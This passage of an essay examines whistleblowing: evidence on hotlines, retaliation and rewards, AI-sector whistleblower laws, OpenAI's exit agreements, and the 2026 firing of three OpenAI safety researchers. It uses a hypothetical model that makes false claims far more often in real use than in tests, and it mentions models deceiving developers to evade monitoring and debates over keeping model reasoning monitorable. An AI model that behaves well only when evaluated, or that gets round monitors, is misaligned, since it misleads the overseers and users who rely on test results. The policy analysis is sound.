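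These results are also correlations. Perhaps the reports let managers fix problems before anyone sued, or perhaps well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. But the results count against the idea that a busy hotline is a sign of a bad company. If it were, the companies with the most reports should have faced more lawsuits. A board should probably worry more when a large company's hotline hardly ever receives a report than when it receives many.

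An active hotline still can't help if employees don't trust it with the problem that matters, as Daihatsu's apparently didn't with the rigged tests.

### What happens to people who report

In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee who exposed the fraud, that person said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many told journalists, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't." But there were only 17 named employees, and all had exposed frauds at large companies.

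Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the US government and keep part of the money. The employees who sued said that their companies mostly ignored their warnings, tried to cover up the problem in 10% of cases and opened an investigation in only 6%. More than a third said they had been fired, and only 21% reported no retaliation. These are one side's accounts, and employees whose companies had fixed the problem would have had less reason to sue.

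The researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same companies. They estimated income from the neighborhoods where people lived, and found that whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6%, or about $6,500, lower over the following ten years. The loss was serious and fell mainly on ordinary employees, but most whistleblowers did not face the ruin that the famous cases suggest. Of 89 whose careers the researchers could follow online, about half moved to a job at least as good as the one they had left.

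### Does protection work?

When the law makes a report a protected disclosure, the employer may not punish the person who made it. Whether this encourages people to report depends on how much of the risk it removes. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Inspectors also found more violations, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely.

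This is better causal evidence than the hotline studies, because the benefits changed for reasons that had little to do with any particular workplace. Another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law fully protecting whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. That figure is an extrapolation, since no real law protects them completely.

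Legal protection against retaliation is often weak. Carrier Management (2022) reports that the US workplace safety regulator decided 2,263 retaliation complaints under its main safety law in fiscal 2021. It dismissed 54% of them and found merit in only 21, fewer than 1%. Some of the rest may have ended in settlements. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who chairs the board of the National Whistleblowers Center, said he had never advised a client to file such a complaint.

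Stronger legal rights can help even without rewards. From the late 1970s, many US states let employees sue if they were fired for reporting wrongdoing or claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that these protections substantially reduced injuries and explained 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had led employees to expose more frauds. Their data ended in 2004, so they could have missed a slower effect.

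### Paying people to report

Since 2010, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act pays 15% to 30%. Dey and colleagues estimated that a whistleblower could expect an average of about $140,000 under that law, about 21 times the annual income loss they measured. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most whistleblowers probably received nothing.

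Rewards do seem to lead more people to report fraud. In healthcare, where False Claims Act rewards are common because the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries (Dyck and colleagues). Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that the rewards caused the gap.

Critics worry that rewards encourage false or opportunistic reports. A disgruntled employee might exaggerate for money or revenge, and someone who expects to be fired might file a report to make the dismissal look like retaliation. Others might let a fraud grow to increase their reward, or go to the government without giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

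Dey and colleagues could test some of these worries because three appeals court decisions had increased the potential rewards in some parts of the United States but not others. They analyzed 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. After the decisions, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The share that ended in a settlement rose by about 3%, whereas it should have fallen if the extra lawsuits had mostly been baseless. The government also spent longer investigating the claims. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have reported the problem internally first.

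So larger rewards did not make the average case worse, although many cases were already weak. Dyck and colleagues also found that a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries. Neither study shows whether people wait for a fraud to grow before reporting it. Very large rewards might also have different effects from the modest increases the courts created. Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan argue that rewards above a certain size can reduce whistleblowing, according to *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (McCombs School of Business).

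On this evidence, rewards and protection work better together than either alone. Protection helps people who want to report but can't afford to lose their jobs, while a reward can compensate those the law fails to protect. But a reward usually arrives years later, if at all, and existing programs cover only some frauds. The False Claims Act applies when a company cheats the government, and the SEC pays for information about violations of securities law. An employee who reports that a product deceives ordinary customers might not qualify for a reward under either program.

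## Protection for AI staff who report

Employers in most of the United States can fire people for any reason the law does not forbid. Employees who report a deceptive AI model therefore need a law that covers them, what they report and whom they tell. Existing laws usually protect someone who tells a manager or a government agency that the company is breaking a specific rule, but rarely someone who tells a journalist or an outside researcher about a worrying model.

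### Laws already in force

The table lists the main laws that an employee of an AI developer in the US or Europe could use. All of them protect people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if it turns out to be wrong.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Emergency court order, legal fees |
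| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Job back, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
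| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities fraud, wire fraud and similar offenses | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Job back, lost pay with interest |
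| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Employees of any company | A breach of securities law | The SEC | Job back, double lost pay |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code. The rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A safety researcher would probably be covered, but an engineer on an ordinary product team probably would not, even if that engineer was the first to notice the deception.

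SB 53 also tries to make internal reports harder to suppress. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must set up an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and send officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses. Such a summary could have alerted Wells Fargo's board to the company's 2004 memo about faked sales.

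New York's position is less clear. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists employee protections among the features of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, but a wiki's summary is not reliable enough for an employee deciding whether to report. The act also doesn't take effect until January 2027. For now, an employee there would do better to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Unlike California's, it covers a serious danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

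The European Union's whistleblower directive, the broadest of these laws, has applied to the AI Act since August 2026. It covers people who work for a developer's contractors and suppliers, and it treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if the conduct is technically legal. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must prove that it had another reason. People may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. But national courts enforce these rights, so an engineer in San Francisco could report to the EU's AI Office and still struggle to get European protection for a job in California.

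Under American securities law, an employee's protection depends on whether the company has listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers warnings to a supervisor, has protected Anthropic's employees since the company went public in November 2026. At a private company such as OpenAI, the Dodd-Frank Act protects an employee who suspects securities fraud, but only after they report it to the SEC. An SEC rule also forbids companies from obstructing such reports, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

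### An engineer with a bad replay

Suppose an engineer in California runs the replay on the invented model and finds that it makes false claims in 11% of real conversations, compared with 2% in the test suite. No law clearly requires a model to behave the same way in real conversations as in tests. The engineer tells a manager, who is annoyed and fires the engineer the next day.

If the company has not yet published the 2% figure, this is probably legal. SB 53 doesn't apply, because false claims in ordinary conversations are not a catastrophic risk. California's general law requires a suspected violation, and so far the company has only a disappointing model. An engineer in New York might be protected if the model gave medical advice, since its errors could then endanger health. An engineer in Europe could argue that a model which behaves well only during evaluation defeats the purpose of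 the AI Act's testing requirements. That argument seems reasonable, but being the first to try it would be risky.

If the company has printed a brochure promising a 2% error rate, the engineer can reasonably believe that this is false advertising, and California's general law protects a report of it to a manager or a government agency. If the company has also given the figure to investors, the engineer can report suspected securities fraud. SB 53 might apply too if the misleading test had measured hacking skills, the company had cited it as evidence that the model posed little catastrophic risk, and the engineer's job included such risks.

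An engineer who reports a model's odd behavior should also report the false claim made to customers. "The model does worse when it isn't being tested" only describes a technical problem. Adding "We are telling customers 2%, our own replay found 11%, and I think that's false advertising" makes it a report of a suspected violation, which gives the manager a much better reason to call a lawyer before doing anything rash.

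But this protection starts late. An AI developer, like Boeing with MCAS, can correct a misleading claim most cheaply before anyone has relied on it. At that stage, an employee who speaks up is helping the company avoid a violation and may have no legal protection for doing so.

An employee who isn't sure can ask a lawyer first. Federal trade secret law lets people show confidential material in confidence to a lawyer or government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover showing it to a journalist, or to a friend at another lab who knows more about evaluations.

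### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a pending federal bill, would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it has a companion bill in the House. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. A June 2026 draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, also included a whistleblower section.

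S. 1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a manager with the power to investigate, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay, and an employer couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court.

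The bill would help the engineer most after the brochure came out, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. Before then, the engineer would have to show both a serious danger and an inadequate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) criticize the second requirement in their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps AI insiders raise concerns. They point out that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could hold a meeting about the danger, do little else and argue that it had responded.

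They support the bill, but they also find people and situations that it would miss.

The first gap concerns external evaluators. Someone who works for an evaluation organization might discover that a developer had published only the favorable results. The bill probably would not protect that person from the developer, because they have no contract with it. SB 53 wouldn't either, since it covers only employees. The developer could respond by ending the evaluator's access, and the evaluator's organization might lose its work as a result. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

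Congress has written whistleblower protections too narrowly before. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, often because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the law also covered employees of contractors.

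Another problem is that AI companies pay staff partly in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether lost pay includes shares an employee has not yet received. If a court counted only salary, double a year's lost pay would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000. That is about one year's total pay, so the company would face almost no penalty and the employee would still lose the shares due in later years.

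Many AI researchers also depend on their employer for a visa. An H-1B visa holder who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and a retaliation case can take years. The analysis recommends letting visa holders stay and work while their complaints are pending.

The bill would cover violations of federal law but not of state AI laws. This omission is odd because most of the rules AI developers could break are currently state rules. A researcher who discovered that a company was ignoring its SB 53 safety framework might have no claim under the federal act.

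Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would have courts presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does. Employers might object that a poor performer could file a report to delay being fired. The presumption would make that more tempting, but an employer with a record of earlier warnings could still rebut the presumption.

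### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can discourage reports without firing anyone. In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned. The company had asked him to sign an agreement never to criticize it. He refused, although he believed he would lose equity he had already earned, worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

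According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the news site Vox reported on May 17 that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such agreements, which also barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, risked losing their vested equity. The practice apparently dated to 2017, and by one later estimate more than 500 people may have signed.

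The agreement was unusually effective at preventing complaints because it also barred anyone who signed from complaining about having signed. The public learned of it only after someone turned down a very large sum of money rather than sign.

Within a day of the Vox article, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested equity. He apologized and said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions. OpenAI told former employees that it had never canceled any vested equity and never would. It dropped the ban on criticizing the company from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees from it, but not those whom the company had also promised not to criticize.

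A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI deserves credit if it never canceled any equity, but employees deciding whether to sign could not have known that it wouldn't.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, create ways to report concerns anonymously, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring.

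The last of the four requests is the hardest for a company to accept. A ban on criticism mostly protects a company's reputation, but a confidentiality agreement can also protect designs that cost billions of dollars to develop. Kokotajlo remained bound by the confidentiality promise he had made when he joined.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged people from contacting regulators. The SEC has not announced any action. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce existing ones. SB 53 now bars developers of the largest models from making contracts that prevent protected disclosures by covered employees.

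### What company policies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy explains how employees can report problems, prohibits retaliation and confirms that they may go to government agencies. According to AIWI, OpenAI was still the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy in January 2026. Anthropic had described its own and promised to publish it.

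Anthropic did better on a narrower measure in the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's assessment of leading AI companies. It received the full 10 points for stating explicitly that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent reports about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

Before the brochure comes out, the law mostly doesn't protect the engineer, but a company's policy could. The company could promise not to punish anyone who reports in good faith that a test result is misleading, even if the misleading result breaks no law. But the employee has to trust the company to keep that promise. AIWI found that OpenAI's protections may be voluntary and not legally binding, and that its policy does not clearly separate the people who investigate reports from the company's lawyers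 and executives. If the launch manager's own boss decides what happens to a report, the one-manager problem recurs.

AI staff often report concerns to their employer first, as workers elsewhere do. Of the six named insiders in AIWI's *Case Studies*, four did so before going to regulators or the public. One of them, Shane Jones, warned Microsoft that its image generator could produce violent and harmful pictures. Microsoft changed the product, and he still worked there in March 2026. These cases can't show how often internal reports end well, because they are well-known cases and AIWI didn't ask the companies for their side.

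### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

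The trouble seems to have begun with a leak about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which the news site The Information covered on September 1. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI tried to find the source of the leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to an AI safety researcher outside the company.

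OpenAI reportedly found that the chats with this researcher, who then worked at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. That is consistent with a leak, but many people in security-conscious jobs use disappearing messages as an ordinary precaution. OpenAI had reason to worry about secrecy at the time, because a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging a room where executives met.

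On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. They added that the article had damaged their own efforts to agree with other companies on limits for models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Each also answered a more specific accusation.

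Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says that the company wrote its policies as it went along and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and coordinated the work with board members and senior executives.

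Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, and said she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's account is less detailed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that the company shared with reporters, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader also "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep outside evaluators, keep models monitorable and let safety staff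 talk openly with outside experts.

OpenAI has given slightly different impressions of METR's role in the dispute. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to communication with METR. But *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

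It's hard to know whom to believe. The three have given specific explanations, which counts in their favor because OpenAI could contradict false ones with records. But they chose which accusations to answer, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. Employers also often avoid discussing the details of dismissals in public. The dispute is about who may discuss safety problems and with whom, since none of the allegations involves a known deceptive release.

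In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### The letter from Congress

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked for answers to their eleven sets of questions by November 13.

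A letter from members of Congress can attract attention, but it doesn't oblige a company to answer. A promise from Altman would add little, because OpenAI already says it doesn't fire people for this. It would be more useful to know what OpenAI counts as safety information and whether an employee may share it with an outside researcher.

The letter also described an episode that more closely resembles the earlier fraud cases. Citing the New York Times, it said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, employees reported the right problem to people who could fix it, and those people put the schedule first. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these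 warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. On the day of the new letter, OpenAI announced that its latest monitors, tested on a replay of the break-in, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead.

### What a court would need to know

If any of the three sued in California, they would first have to show that they had made a protected disclosure. That could be hard, because METR and Redwood Research are private organizations, and neither SB 53 nor California's general law protects reports to them. So even if OpenAI fired Korbak purely because of how he talked to METR, the firing might be legal.

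They would have a stronger case if they had also warned someone inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed the loss of monitorability with board members and executives. The law could protect what he said if he told them, with reasonable cause to believe it, that this loss created a catastrophic danger or that the company was breaking SB 53. A general argument about the direction of research might not be specific enough.

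They would then have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. A court would ask who made the decision, what those people had heard about the reports, and when. The 90-day presumption under California's general law could help with any report made after early July.

The burden would then shift to OpenAI, which under SB 53 would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the same person for legitimate reasons even without the report. Finding a real violation wouldn't be enough. Suppose OpenAI discovered that five employees had used disappearing messages to discuss work with outsiders, and it warned four but fired the one who had criticized a launch. The fired employee should probably win, but if OpenAI had fired all five, it should probably win.

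Much of this depends on records that only OpenAI or the other people in the conversations hold. Wang's account may be the easiest to check, because the IT department should have her requests and the mail system should show when she opened the message. A court could compare Korbak's messages to METR with the policies in force when he sent them. The Signal chats are harder to check. If the messages have disappeared, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove whether they contained secrets.

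### Guarding secrets while allowing reports

OpenAI has legitimate secrets. A competitor could save a lot of money by learning how Astra works, and some details could help people who want to misuse it. If any employee could share model designs with an outside expert by citing a safety concern, the company couldn't enforce confidentiality.

Yet external evaluators depend on employees who speak freely. An evaluator may not know which logs exist until someone on the team mentions them. If employees think a poorly judged message could get them fired, they will answer only what they are asked, much as Cruise's staff planned to do with NHTSA. Wang wrote that her former colleagues would conclude that people who "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups" could be next.

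*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two co-authors, 2026) argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch founded AIWI and has an obvious interest in stronger whistleblower laws. The comparison is also a little unfair, since a promise to give METR access under an agreement isn't a promise to let employees message anyone they like. But METR's access would be poor if the staff assigned to help the evaluators couldn't tell what they were allowed to say.

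The two sides apparently agree on more than the dispute suggests. The three researchers accept that some information must stay secret, and OpenAI says it wants its staff to work with outsiders. They disagree about what staff were allowed to share last summer. A company can avoid such a dispute if, before an evaluation begins, it writes down what staff may share and names someone who can answer questions quickly. It could also keep its staff's conversations with the evaluator on a system that both organizations record, so that neither has to rely on memory or a search of someone's phone.

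An employee may still think the company is using secrecy to hide a deceptive model. Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public if official reports had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious, with an exception for classified information. This is close to what European law already allows. An AI company would object that it can't recover a secret once a newspaper has printed it, and that an employee may misjudge how serious a danger is.

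A regulator is a better first recipient of a staff report than a newspaper because it can examine the evidence without publishing it. But the regulator must be able to tell a defeat device from a bad test, and act before the system launches. The California regulator that caught Volkswagen had its own laboratory and engineers who could redesign the test. An attorney general's office that receives a replay result will need people who can rerun the replay.
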